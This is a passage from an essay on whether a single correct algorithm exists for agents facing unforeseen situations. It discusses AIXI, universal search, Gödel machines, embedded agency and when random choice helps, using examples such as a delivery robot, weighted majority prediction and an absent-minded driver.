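The assumption often fails. Chakravarty and colleagues point out that the risks of catching HIV from a shared needle and from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is. They mention an experiment by Becker and colleagues with results consistent with reverse Bayesianism. They also mention a criticism by Chambers and Hayashi, who showed that the theory does not uniquely predict which available action someone will choose when they discover a new outcome.

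In later work, Karni and Vierø (2014) considered agents who expect to discover outcomes that they cannot yet describe. Such an agent assigns a probability and a value to meeting something unknown. The captain could therefore have included "something nobody has thought of" in his original list, with a probability of perhaps 0.05. That might have persuaded him to carry extra food, which is useful in many emergencies, but not to bring an interpreter for a language he had never heard of.

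## The reply that a correct algorithm exists even if nobody knows it

The captain could set aside a probability for something nobody had thought of, but he still would not know what to do when he met it. A defender of algorithms can reply that the captain's ignorance doesn't matter, because in any situation some action is best and some algorithm produces it, even if nobody can identify that algorithm beforehand.

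This reply can mean two very different things, depending on the order of "every" and "some":

- For every situation, some program gives the right action.
- Some program gives the right action in every situation.

For every situation, there is trivially some program that gives the right action. If a driver at Turing's faulty traffic lights should either stop or go, then either a program that always prints "stop" or one that always prints "go" is right. But each program would work in few other situations, and we can't choose between them without already knowing what the driver should do.

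The claim that one program works in every environment is much stronger than the claim that each environment has some program that works in it. The stronger claim is false if "right" means as good as an agent could do if it knew its environment, because two environments can look the same and call for opposite actions. Suppose the delivery robot must first choose between two unmarked doors. In one building, the left door leads to the offices and the right door leads to a flight of stairs that would wreck the robot. In another building, the doors are reversed. The robot has observed nothing yet, so a deterministic program chooses the same door in both buildings and wrecks the robot in one of them. A program that tosses a coin has an even chance of wrecking it in each. No policy, computable or not, is safe in both buildings. Even without such traps, the diagonal proof rules out a computable learner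 that succeeds on every computable sequence.

The stronger claim becomes true if we fix one environment and a limited number of steps. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, a paper about an idealised agent called AIXI, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out that there are only finitely many policies in this case, so the best one fits in a finite table and is computable. For example, suppose the robot chooses between two lifts ten times, and after each choice it observes only whether the wait was short or long. It may have to choose after any of 1,023 possible sequences of observations, so a table needs 1,023 bits, one for each sequence. One of the roughly 9 × 10^307 possible tables is best, but this doesn't tell us which. Leike and Hutter therefore ask the harder question of whether one program, given any number of steps, can output the best policy for that number. They prove that for some environments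 no program can.

### Sevens in π

A well-known example from mathematics has the same gap between existence and knowledge. The problem is to decide, for any whole number *n*, whether the decimal digits of π contain *n* sevens in a row. If they contain runs of sevens of every length, a program that always answers "yes" is correct. If the longest run has length *k*, a program that answers "yes" up to *k* and "no" above it is correct. One of these programs must be right, so the problem is computable. The argument does not show which program it is, and it does not use any of the digits of π.

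Looking at the digits helps only a little. According to *Intuitionists need new examples* (2005), ten sevens in a row start at digit 22,869,046,249, so *k* is at least 10 if it exists. Rapaport and Velleman (2009), answering a question on a philosophy website, explained that an infinite run is impossible because π would then be rational. It is harder to determine whether there is a run of 1,000. If the digits behave like random ones, we should expect to search about 10^1000 of them to find one, and an unsuccessful search would never prove that there is none.

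Intuitionists, the mathematicians who follow L. E. J. Brouwer, reject the argument because they accept that something exists only if we have a way to construct it. They do not accept "one of these programs is right" until we can show which one. Their traditional example of an unsettled question was whether the digits 0123456789 occur in π, until a computer found them. Someone building a robot can accept the ordinary proof and still not know which program to install.

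The argument also depends on the question having a simple pattern of answers. Suppose we ask instead whether the digits of *n* itself occur somewhere in π. If some numbers are missing, they need not follow any pattern that a program could reproduce, so we can't conclude that an algorithm exists. When a problem covers infinitely many situations, we have to prove for that particular problem that a single correct algorithm exists.

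### Running every program at once

An unknown algorithm can still be useful, because one program can run all the others. Leonid Levin used this idea in 1973 for problems whose solutions are easy to check. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) explains Levin's method and a simpler version by Li and Vitányi.

Suppose the robot needs a route that passes 40 offices and is no longer than two kilometres. Such a route may be hard to find, but anyone can check one by adding up the distances. The simpler search lists all possible programs and gives them turns. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second remaining step, and so on, so the order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Whenever a program outputs a route, the search uses that program's turns to check it, and stops if the route is short enough.

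| Program | Steps on which it runs | Share of the time | When it completes 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 1/2 | step 199 |
| 2 | 2, 6, 10, 14, … | 1/4 | step 398 |
| 3 | 4, 12, 20, 28, … | 1/8 | step 796 |
| 4 | 8, 24, 40, 56, … | 1/16 | step 1,592 |

Most of the programs produce nonsense or run forever, but each can use only its own share of the time. If program 3 would find and check a good route in 100 steps, the search finishes by step 796, and nobody had to identify program 3 in advance. In general, if program *k* needs *t* steps, the search needs at most 2^*k* × *t* steps. The factor 2^*k* doesn't depend on the number of offices, so as problems get harder, the search's running time grows no faster than that of the best program in the list.

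The slowdown factor is also the method's weakness. Levin's version gives a program of ℓ bits a 2^(−ℓ) share of the computing time, so a program of 200 bits, the length of 25 typed characters, runs about 10^60 times slower than it would alone. Hutter notes that researchers have nevertheless solved some rather difficult machine learning problems with this kind of search.

Universal search is a fixed, deterministic procedure that works by trial and error, and it requires that a good program exist, not that anyone know it. It therefore supports the reply much better than the example of π does. But it also needs a quick way to check results, and many novel situations lack one. The robot cannot check an unmarked door without going through it. Hutter counts reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, among the problems that do not have the form universal search requires.

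### Matching the fastest provable algorithm

Hutter's own algorithm does without the quick check. It needs an exact specification of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and it looks for faster programs by looking for proofs. It divides its time among three tasks:

1. It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs. When one proves that some program always gives the specified output within a stated time bound, the algorithm adds that program to a list.
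2. It spends another 10% calculating the listed time bounds for the current input, and keeps track of the program with the lowest.
3. It spends the remaining 80% running the program that currently has the lowest bound, for 1 step, then 2, then 4, then 8 and so on, until a run finishes.

Let *p* be any program that provably solves the problem within a provable time bound *t*(*x*) on input *x*. Hutter proves that his algorithm takes at most

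5 × *t*(*x*) + *d* × (the time needed to calculate *t*(*x*)) + *c*

steps, where *c* and *d* depend on *p* but not on *x*.

Hutter's example is multiplying two square tables of numbers with *n* rows each. The standard method takes about 2*n*³ steps, and a faster one takes a number proportional to *n*^2.81. Hutter did not know whether any method takes only about *n*² log *n*. But if a provable one exists, his algorithm is at most about five times slower on large enough tables, even if nobody has discovered that method.

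The overhead *c* makes this useless in practice. The algorithm may have to go through every shorter proof before it finds the right one, and each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. For a proof of only 1,000 bits, Hutter's formula gives more than 10^300 steps. A computer that had performed 10^18 steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36. The algorithm can save its progress so that it takes these steps only once per problem, but it could never finish them even once.

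Hutter also says that his theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems. A tenant's request that the delivery robot keep a parcel secret is one such problem. The algorithm has no statement to prove until somebody specifies exactly what counts as keeping the secret.

### A program that rewrites itself

Levin's search never reduces its large constant-factor slowdown because it cannot change how it searches. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a program that can rewrite any part of its code, including the part that looks for improvements.

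The machine starts with an ordinary learning program, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. It also stores axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its goal, the cost of computing, and whatever its designer assumes about the environment. The searcher uses a form of Levin's method to try out programs that write proofs. It is looking for a proof that

expected utility of switching to the new code now > expected utility of keeping the current code.

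Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine in an environment where pressing a lever always gives a reward, but whose initial program goes through a long preparation that gives none. With suitable axioms, there may be a short proof that the machine should abandon the preparation and start pressing the lever. When the machine finds such a proof, it switches.

The value of keeping the current code includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. If switching now is worth 100 but waiting is worth 120, the inequality stating that switching is worth more is false, and consistent axioms cannot prove it. Schmidhuber calls the rewrites "globally optimal" for this reason, though only relative to the axioms and the initial search method.

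The machine can replace all its software, but it still follows a fixed procedure in Turing's sense, because its hardware applies the same rule at every step.

The machine cannot make a change unless it can prove that the change is an improvement, and because of Gödel's theorem, some real improvements may be unprovable. Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry us, because people cannot do much about unprovable improvements either. That is doubtful, since people often adopt a change because it worked when they tried it. A better answer available to him is that the axioms may include probabilities, so the machine has to prove only that a change improves its *expected* result. But this proof is reliable only if the axioms are accurate. When the cleaners change the floor wax, a machine whose axioms assume its wheels never slip might prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial. The later Darwin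 Gödel Machine tests its changes instead of proving their value.

### AIXI as a single rule for every environment

No agent can do as well as possible in every environment, but one rule might still do best on average. The best-known candidate is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It extends Solomonoff's method of prediction to an agent that acts. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its formula, which is easier to read in two parts:

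*w* = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), over all programs *q* for which *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ

*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ*r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) × *w*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *k*, *m* | the present step and the last step |
| *a*, *o*, *r* | an action, an observation and a reward, with the step as a subscript |
| *q* | a program that might be the environment |
| *U* | a universal machine, which can run any program |
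| ℓ(*q*) | the length of *q* in bits |
| *w* | the total weight of the programs that would answer these actions with these observations and rewards |
| Σ(*or*) | a sum over everything the agent might observe and receive at that step |
| max(*a*) | the value of the best action at that step |
| arg max(*a*) | the best action itself |

AIXI considers every program that fits its history so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. It then calculates which action has the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose the best action at each later step.

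Suppose only two programs fit what the delivery robot has seen, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter program gets four times the weight, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Both programs give a reward of 1 for every ride in lift A. For lift B, the shorter program gives nothing and the longer one gives 3 per ride. With one ride left, B has an expected reward of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so the robot takes A. With ten rides left, taking A every time gives a total of 10. Trying B first has an expected total of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 30 = 13.2, because the robot can return to A if B gives nothing. The robot therefore tries B. AIXI explores when what it could learn raises the total reward it expects, and it does so without making random choices.

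*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) states exactly what makes AIXI optimal. No other agent has a higher expected reward when we weight all computable environments as AIXI does, though AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. If physics is computable, the computable environments include every environment that could physically exist. AIXI therefore makes precise the claim that one correct rule exists, but it is not an algorithm, because nothing can compute the weights.

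Leike and Hutter show that AIXI in its standard form is not even limit-computable, partly because it may have to determine whether two actions have exactly the same value, which successively better estimates might never settle. Their version that accepts any action close enough to the best is limit-computable. Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which does at least as well as any agent limited to time *t* and length *l*, in a sense that again depends on proofs. It needs about *t* × 2^*l* steps. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that the ideal AIXI policy ignores the resources the agent uses for computation.

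A simple table can nevertheless come very close to AIXI's performance. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a table that copies AIXI's choices for a set number of steps and then always takes the same action. If each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, a table that covers 100 steps loses at most 0.9^100, or less than 0.003%, of the maximum total reward. As with the sevens in π, the algorithm exists, but we have no way to find out what the table contains.

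### How much depends on the prior

AIXI's weights depend on the choice of *U*, which amounts to a choice of programming language. A program that is short in one language may be long in another. The choice matters little for predicting computable sequences, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. But Leike and Hutter show that it can be disastrous for an agent that acts.

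"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" describes a "dogmatic" set of starting probabilities, or prior, that can keep AIXI to almost any computable policy. Suppose the policy is for a robot always to take lift A, which gives an average reward of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The prior gives a probability of 0.99 to an environment that behaves normally as long as the robot takes A, but never gives any reward once it takes B. Trying B is then worth at most 0.01, so the robot keeps taking A. Every ride in A fits this environment just as well as the normal ones, so the threat's probability never falls and the robot never learns what B would actually do.

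With one such prior, AIXI predicts only a third of the bits correctly in a task that rewards each correct prediction, which is worse than flipping a coin. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy, even doing nothing, some prior lets that policy score almost as well as possible. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXI*tl* from acting at all.

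Defenders of AIXI can reply that nobody would choose these priors. Leike and Hutter agree that the priors are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We could require programs to translate easily into some reference language, but then we would have to choose that language. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory that depends on *U*. Their result undermines the idea that logic alone picks out one correct rule for every agent, but it does not show that AIXI would do badly with a sensible prior.

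More exploration also helps, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a proof that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, eventually performs close to the best possible in every computable environment.

### Why an agent inside its world cannot be AIXI

Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller, sees it only on the screen, and can hold every possible version of it in his head. A real agent is more like Emmy, who lives inside the world she tries to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate model of it. She is also made of the same materials as everything else, so the world can alter how she thinks.

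AIXI cannot represent Emmy's position. All its hypotheses are computable programs, and AIXI is not computable, so none of them describes a world with AIXI in it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain that AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. If AIXI controlled the delivery robot, it could not account for water in the robot's circuits changing its later choices.

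Wyeth and Hutter examine a simple repair, in which the agent treats its actions as coming from the same program as its observations. They prove that such an agent can fail to learn even an environment that just repeats each action back to it, if an adversary picks the actions. It is unknown whether the agent would ever pick those actions itself. They prefer a different repair that uses a "reflective oracle", an idealised source of answers about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. The agent's hypotheses can then include agents like itself. A limit-computable reflective oracle exists, but the agent still needs unlimited computing power.

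### Rules the agent cannot access

Someone could accept all this and still say that a correct rule exists and agents just have trouble following it. The question is then whether a rule can be correct for an agent who cannot tell what it requires. The philosopher Frank Jackson thought that a guide to action must be "present to the agent's mind". On his view, it is not enough that an action would have the best results, because the agent may have no idea that it would.

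Isaacs and Levinstein disagree in *Decision Theory without Luminosity*. Their example is Jane, who thinks there is a 50% chance of rain but is only 50% confident that she thinks this. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her probability of rain is *not* 50% and costs her $1 if it is. By her estimate, the bet is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, so under standard decision theory she should take it. But she is certain to lose $1, because her probability of rain *is* 50%.

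Isaacs and Levinstein propose that an agent should maximise expected utility given its actual probabilities, values and available actions, whether or not it knows what they are. Under this rule, Jane would refuse the bet. To show where the rule could be practical, they imagine building a robot called Hal. The builder cannot make Hal certain of its own probabilities, but can write a decision program that uses them directly. Hal would turn down Jane's bet without being able to explain why.

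Under this proposal, such an agent would bet its life for a nickel that its probabilities and values are exactly what they are, even though it expects to die. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that the agent may consider its own behavior mad, but they argue that standard theory cannot meet Jackson's requirement either. If Jane thinks rain is likely but doesn't know that she thinks so, under standard theory she should still bet on rain, for a reason she can't identify.

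They are right that an agent can follow a rule without knowing what the rule requires. A thermostat turns on the heating at 18 degrees without any beliefs about the temperature. Jackson's requirement may be reasonable for advice to a person, but an agent that meets something new needs only a mechanism that produces a good response.

But there has to be such a mechanism. Hal's program can use Hal's probabilities because they are stored inside Hal. Isaacs and Levinstein say we might also build an agent whose actions depended on its true height, if something in it were sensitive to height. An agent that acted on every truth, known or unknown, would be "rather harder to build". The rule "do whatever is in fact best" requires an agent of that kind. The rule picks out the correct door in each of the two buildings, but nothing the robot contains or observes differs between them, so no program could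 make the robot follow it.

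## What random choice adds to an agent

A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two unmarked doors at least avoids certain disaster in one of the buildings. People who say that agents need *nondeterministic* trial and error may have this kind of advantage in mind.

### The averaging argument

Suppose 70% of the buildings the robot might be in have the offices on the left. The robot is safe with probability 0.7 if it always goes left, and 0.5 if it tosses a fair coin. If it goes left with probability 0.7, to match the share of buildings with offices on the left, it is safe with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. No random mixture of left and right is safer than always going left.

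The same is true whenever the possible situations have fixed probabilities. Let *V*(*d*) be the expected reward of a deterministic policy *d*. An agent that makes random choices could toss all its coins before it starts, write down the results and look them up as it needs them. Once it has the list, it is following a deterministic policy. A randomised policy therefore amounts to picking each deterministic policy *d* with some probability *q*(*d*), and its expected reward is

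Σ *q*(*d*) *V*(*d*) ≤ max *V*(*d*).

A randomised policy's expected value is a weighted average of the expected values of the deterministic policies it chooses between. An average can't be higher than every number that goes into it, so at least one of those deterministic policies does at least as well as the randomised one. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) presents this as the standard Bayesian argument against randomising. Tossing a coin between two equally good options doesn't change the expected value.

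The proof assumes that the probabilities of the situations stay the same whatever policy the agent uses, that the agent can remember its list of tosses, and that computing takes no time or other resources. It shows that a good deterministic policy exists, but not how to find it.

### Yudkowsky's thesis and Aaronson's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, defended a broad version of this argument in 2008. In *Worse Than Random*, he accepted that adding noise can improve a program, but only if some step was doing worse than random. His example is a lock with four positions and 20 possible numbers for each, which makes 160,000 combinations. A program that keeps entering the same wrong combination will never open it. Entering random combinations opens it after 160,000 tries on average, but going through them in order takes only about 80,000. *Finding passwords by random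 walks* (2009) also found that random search for a password takes at least twice as long as systematic search.

Yudkowsky argued in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008) that anyone who seems to have proved that randomising improves an algorithm should look for a mistake or a strange assumption. He quoted the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who thought that every randomised method has a better non-random alternative that takes more thought.

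Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, agreed in the comments on the post that chance never helps on average if we fix the probabilities of the inputs. But he said it can help a great deal if we want a method that works well on every input.

Aaronson's first example was a string of bits in which either a third or two thirds are 1s. A small random sample will probably show which. A commenter objected that the comparison was unfair because the deterministic method had to be certain and the random one did not. Aaronson then offered an example in which both methods end with certainty. Exactly a quarter of the bits are 1s, all in one half of the string. The task is to find out which half by looking at one bit at a time.

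With 1,000 bits, one half contains 250 ones and 250 zeros, and the other half contains only zeros. Finding a single 1 shows which half contains the ones. But for any fixed search order, some layouts have zeros in all of the first 250 places checked. The ones could then still be in either half, because each half has at least 250 unchecked places, so the search needs a 251st look.

Now suppose the search picks one of the 1,000 positions at random each time, with repeats allowed. Each look finds a 1 with probability 250/1,000, or one quarter, so the search takes 4 looks on average, however the 1s are arranged. (Aaronson first gave the average as 2, then accepted a correction.) The probability that it needs more than 20 looks is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%.

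Commenters pointed out that a deterministic search could do just as well on average if all the layouts were equally likely. It could even do slightly better. A search that alternates between the halves and never looks at the same bit twice takes about 3.5 looks on average, as we would expect from the averaging argument, but it takes 501 looks on its worst layout.

Yudkowsky thought "in the worst case" was a misleading phrase for this. In his view, it means that the environment is a hostile superintelligence that can read everything in the agent's mind except the bits labelled "random". Aaronson answered that computer scientists consider the worst case because they don't want to assume they know how likely each input is, not because they believe the world is hostile.

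A fixed rule can meet its worst case even when no opponent is trying to cause it. Quicksort, a common sorting method, picks one item from a list and divides the others into those that belong before it and those that belong after it, then does the same with each part. If it always picks the first item, its worst case is a list that is already in order, and such lists are common. Sorting 1,000 items then takes 499,500 comparisons, while picking items at random takes about 11,000 on average. Always picking the middle item would fix this case, but other lists would then trigger the worst case.

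One commenter generalized this argument. The worst input for a short program has a short description, namely "the worst input for this program", and the sequences that defeat simple predictors are simple for the same reason. Anyone who thinks simple patterns are more likely, as Solomonoff's method of prediction assumes, should therefore give the worst input a noticeable probability.

Yudkowsky was right that the coin doesn't make the agent better at judging where the ones are. It only prevents the layout from matching the order of the search. Aaronson was also right that this protection is worth having when we can't say how likely each layout is, as is often the case for an agent in unforeseen circumstances. Yudkowsky replied that an environment we can't treat as effectively random probably has enough structure to exploit. That may be true, but the agent first has to find that structure,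 and the random search works in the meantime.

Scientists assign patients to treatments by chance for a similar reason. According to Icard, the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that nobody could list all the differences between patients that might affect the result. Suppose the delivery robot compares two sets of tyres by using one on odd days and the other on even days. If tenants send heavier parcels on odd days, the comparison will be unfair to one set. Choosing the set by coin toss each morning breaks the link between tyres and parcel weight on average, even though the robot's designer never thought of parcel weights. If the designer does know about them, it is better to give each set the same weights to carry, as a Bayesian would recommend.

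### Turing on random search

Turing compared systematic and random search in 1950, when he suggested that a learning machine should probably include a random element. His example was to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. We could try 51, 52, 53 and so on, or pick numbers at random. He thought random search had the advantage that we don't need to keep track of what we have tried, and the disadvantage that we may try the same number twice. Systematic search might have to get through an enormous block of numbers with no solutions in it.

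Systematic search does better in his example. The only solution is 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. Starting from 51, we reach it on the 31st try. Picking at random from the 149 numbers between 50 and 200 takes 149 tries on average, with about a 19% chance of finding 81 within 31 tries.

Turing's argument for random search was about problems with many solutions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates work. Random search takes 10 tries on average, wherever the solutions are on the list. Systematic search takes at most 10 tries if the solutions are evenly spaced, but 901 if they are the last 100. Turing preferred random search because he thought a great many forms of behaviour would satisfy a machine's teacher.

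This does not quite follow, because having many solutions does not make them likely to be at the end of the list. The case for random search is that it works equally well wherever the solutions are. Turing added that evolution could not search systematically, since it cannot keep track of which combinations of genes it has tried. This is a separate argument for chance, based on limited memory, and the averaging argument does not refute it.

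### Weighted majority

The algorithm in the title of Yudkowsky's post was his hardest case, because a proof seems to show that chance improves it. *Learning from Experts* (Charikar, 2013) explains the algorithm with a stock whose price goes up or down each day. Every morning *n* experts predict the direction, and we must use their predictions to make our own. Following the majority isn't safe, because the majority could be wrong every day while one expert is always right.

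Weighted majority starts by giving each expert a weight of 1. It predicts whichever direction has more total weight, and at the end of each day it halves the weight of every expert who was wrong.

Let *M* be the number of mistakes the algorithm makes and *m* the number the best expert makes. The total weight starts at *n*. Whenever the algorithm is wrong, at least half the weight was behind the wrong prediction, and that part is halved, so the total falls to at most three quarters of what it was. The best expert still has a weight of (1/2)^*m* at the end, and the total can't be less than that. Therefore

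(1/2)^*m* ≤ *n* × (3/4)^*M*, which gives *M* ≤ 2.41 (*m* + log₂ *n*).

The randomised version predicts each direction with a probability equal to its share of the weight. If a fraction *F* of the weight is wrong on some day, the algorithm is wrong with probability *F*, and the total weight is multiplied by 1 − *F*/2, which is at most *e*^(−*F*/2). Adding up the values of *F* gives the expected number of mistakes, E[*M*], so

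(1/2)^*m* ≤ *n* × *e*^(−E[*M*]/2), which gives E[*M*] ≤ 1.39*m* + 2 ln *n*.

Suppose there are 16 experts and the best makes 100 mistakes. Weighted majority makes at most 250, while the randomised version makes at most about 144 on average. Charikar shows that cutting the weights by a quarter instead of a half changes the randomised bound to 1.15*m* + 4 ln *n*, or about 126.

The randomised version has the better bound because it does better on days when the weight is almost evenly split. If 51% of the weight is on the wrong prediction, weighted majority is certain to be wrong, but the randomised version is wrong with probability 0.51.

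### Whether the two bounds are comparable

Yudkowsky had two objections to the conclusion that chance had improved the algorithm. First, a smaller upper bound does not prove better performance. If one algorithm can make at most 1,000 mistakes and another at most 100, both may still make 8. Second, the randomised bound holds only if the random bits are kept secret from any adversary who chooses the outcomes.

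Several commenters thought that the bounds weren't comparable, since one covers every run and the other is only an average. On an extremely unlucky run, the randomised version could be wrong every day. Yudkowsky disagreed, because the experts' weights change in the same way in both versions. Both bounds cover the worst possible sequence of prices, and the randomised version's bound averages only over the algorithm's own tosses.

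No deterministic predictor can guarantee fewer than twice as many mistakes as the best expert, so a better proof for the deterministic version could not close the gap with the randomised one. As in the earlier proof, an adversary who knows the predictor can make the price do the opposite of every prediction. Suppose one expert always predicts a rise and the other always predicts a fall. After 100 days, the predictor has made 100 mistakes, but one of the experts has made at most 50. The randomised version makes at most about 71 on average over the same period, if the adversary cannot see its tosses in advance.

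But this result requires an adversary. If experts holding 30% of the weight are wrong every day for 100 days, weighted majority makes no mistakes, while the randomised version makes 30 on average. Yudkowsky predicted that the deterministic version would usually do better on real problems, and a commenter found that it did better in a simulation where experts made independent errors.

On any given sequence of prices, the deterministic version, weighted majority, makes at most twice as many mistakes as the randomised version makes on average. It makes a mistake only on days when at least half the weight is on wrong predictions, and on those days the randomised version has at least an even chance of making one too. Random choice therefore at best halves the loss here, as it does against the sequences that defeat every computable predictor.

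Chance can also help when nobody is hostile. Suppose two delivery robots with the same program meet in a narrow corridor. Both move to the left wall, are still face to face, then both move to the right wall, and keep repeating this forever. If each tosses a coin to choose a wall, they have an even chance of passing at every attempt, so they need two attempts on average. The averaging argument doesn't apply, because changing one robot's program also changes the other's. A rule that the robot with the lower serial number goes left would work even better, but it requires the robots to have different numbers and to know them.

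### What chance cannot make computable

Random choice lets a machine produce infinite sequences that no algorithm can. If a robot tosses a fair coin forever and records the results, the probability that any program prints the same sequence is zero, because there are more infinite sequences than programs. But the robot can't decide which sequence it gets. In 1956, Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that if a machine with a fair coin has a positive chance of printing a particular infinite sequence, an ordinary program can print that sequence too.

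Suppose the machine prints the right sequence with a probability above one half. A program can then find any bit, such as the tenth, by simulating the machine on all possible runs of tosses and lengthening them until runs with a total probability above one half agree on that bit. The bit they agree on must be right, because the runs that give the wrong bit have a total probability below one half. If the machine's chance of success is smaller, it still rises above one half after some finite list of opening tosses, and we can build that list into the program.

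So tossing coins would not enable the delivery robot to follow the list of programs and take lift A whenever the day's program prints digits forever. Its chance of getting every day right would be zero. The theorem has an exception for coins whose probability of heads is an uncomputable number. A machine could toss such a coin many times and estimate as many digits of that number as needed. But the coin would already contain the uncomputable information, and nobody knows how to make one that contains the answers to a question we care about.

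In 1989, Leonard Pitt proved a similar result for Gold's task of identifying functions in the limit. If a randomised learner succeeds on every function in a class with probability above one half, some deterministic learner does too.

When the required probability of success is exactly one half, random choice can help. Some functions are 0 from some point on, and a learner can identify these by always guessing that the remaining values are 0. Other functions start with the number of a program that computes them, so a learner can read off the answer. No deterministic learner can identify all the functions of both kinds, but a learner that tosses a coin at the start to choose between the two methods has at least an even chance of identifying each one. Pitt proved that lower probabilities of success correspond to teams of deterministic learners in which at least one succeeds. No finite team can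 identify every computable function, so Gold's theorem still holds for learners that choose at random.

### Whether chance saves time

Randomised algorithms are often the fastest ones we know. To test whether a huge number is prime, for instance, we can pick smaller numbers at random and do a quick calculation with each. If the huge number isn't prime, each calculation has at least a 3 in 4 chance of showing this, so the chance that 20 calculations all miss it is below one in 10^11. Mathematicians didn't find a deterministic test with a comparable speed guarantee until 2002, and it is slower in practice.

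Complexity theorists ask whether every efficient randomised program has an efficient deterministic replacement. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a deterministic program can answer in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input's length. BPP is the class that a randomised program can answer in polynomial time with at least a two-thirds chance of being right on every input. Running the program 101 times and taking the majority answer cuts the chance of error to below one in a thousand. Every question in P is also in BPP, but nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same.

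*Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) describes whether P = BPP as an unsolved question, though most computer scientists now believe the two are equal. In October 2026, *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) still assumed P = BPP in a theorem. AI systems have since settled some related questions. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI and Anthropic each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but this does not determine whether P = BPP.

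Most researchers expect that P = BPP because of a 1997 result by Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson. They showed that the two classes are equal if some problem solvable in exponential time also requires circuits of exponential size. That assumption seems very plausible, but plausible assumptions about hardness can be wrong. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, reports that an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption about how long it takes to determine whether logical formulas can be satisfied. Impagliazzo and Wigderson's assumption is different and could still be true.

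Researchers have also removed the randomness from particular algorithms. Since the 1980s, there has been a randomised method that uses many parallel processors to pair people off very quickly when we know who is willing to date whom. *Bipartite Matching Is in NC* describes a deterministic method, found in 2026, that is also very fast in parallel.

Even if P = BPP were proved, random choice would still be useful in practice, because an equivalent deterministic program could be much slower. If it squared the number of steps, a million-step calculation would take a trillion steps.

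### When pseudorandom numbers are enough

Most programs that make "random" choices use a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that turns a short starting number, called a seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so an agent with a fixed seed is deterministic by the definition used here.

Impagliazzo and Wigderson's proof depends on generators of this kind. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) states the general result. From a function that is hard enough to compute, we can build a generator that stretches about *d* log *n* random bits into *n* bits, where *d* is a constant. No circuit of size *n* can distinguish the output from truly random bits with an advantage of more than 1/*n*.

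Suppose a randomised algorithm needs 1,000 random bits and *d* is 3. The seed then has about 30 bits, so there are about a billion possible seeds. A deterministic program can run the algorithm once with each seed and take the majority answer. If the algorithm is small enough, this answer must be right, because an algorithm that behaved very differently on the generator's output than on random bits could be used to tell the two apart.

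In practice, pseudorandom numbers are enough when nothing the agent deals with is likely to match the generator's patterns. A robot that uses them to decide when to try the other lift will learn as much as one that flips a real coin. But matches do occur, and Aaronson mentions in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post that people have had strange problems with simulations because of the generators they used.

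Pseudorandom numbers are not enough against an opponent who knows both the generator and the seed. A lift controller that knows both can predict each choice the robot will make and send the lift it will choose to the top floor. If the seed is secret, the controller has to work out the seed from the robot's past choices. Cryptographers design generators that make this take an impractical amount of computing, although their security depends on unproved assumptions. An agent may therefore need true randomness only once, to choose the seed.

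### Agents with little memory

In 1997, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described an absent-minded driver. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to take the second exit from a motorway. The first exit leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0. If he misses both, he has to stay at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

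A deterministic driver has to do the same thing at both exits. If he always turns off, he gets 0, and if he always drives on, he gets 1. Now suppose that he drives on with probability *p* at each exit. He gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so his expected result is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

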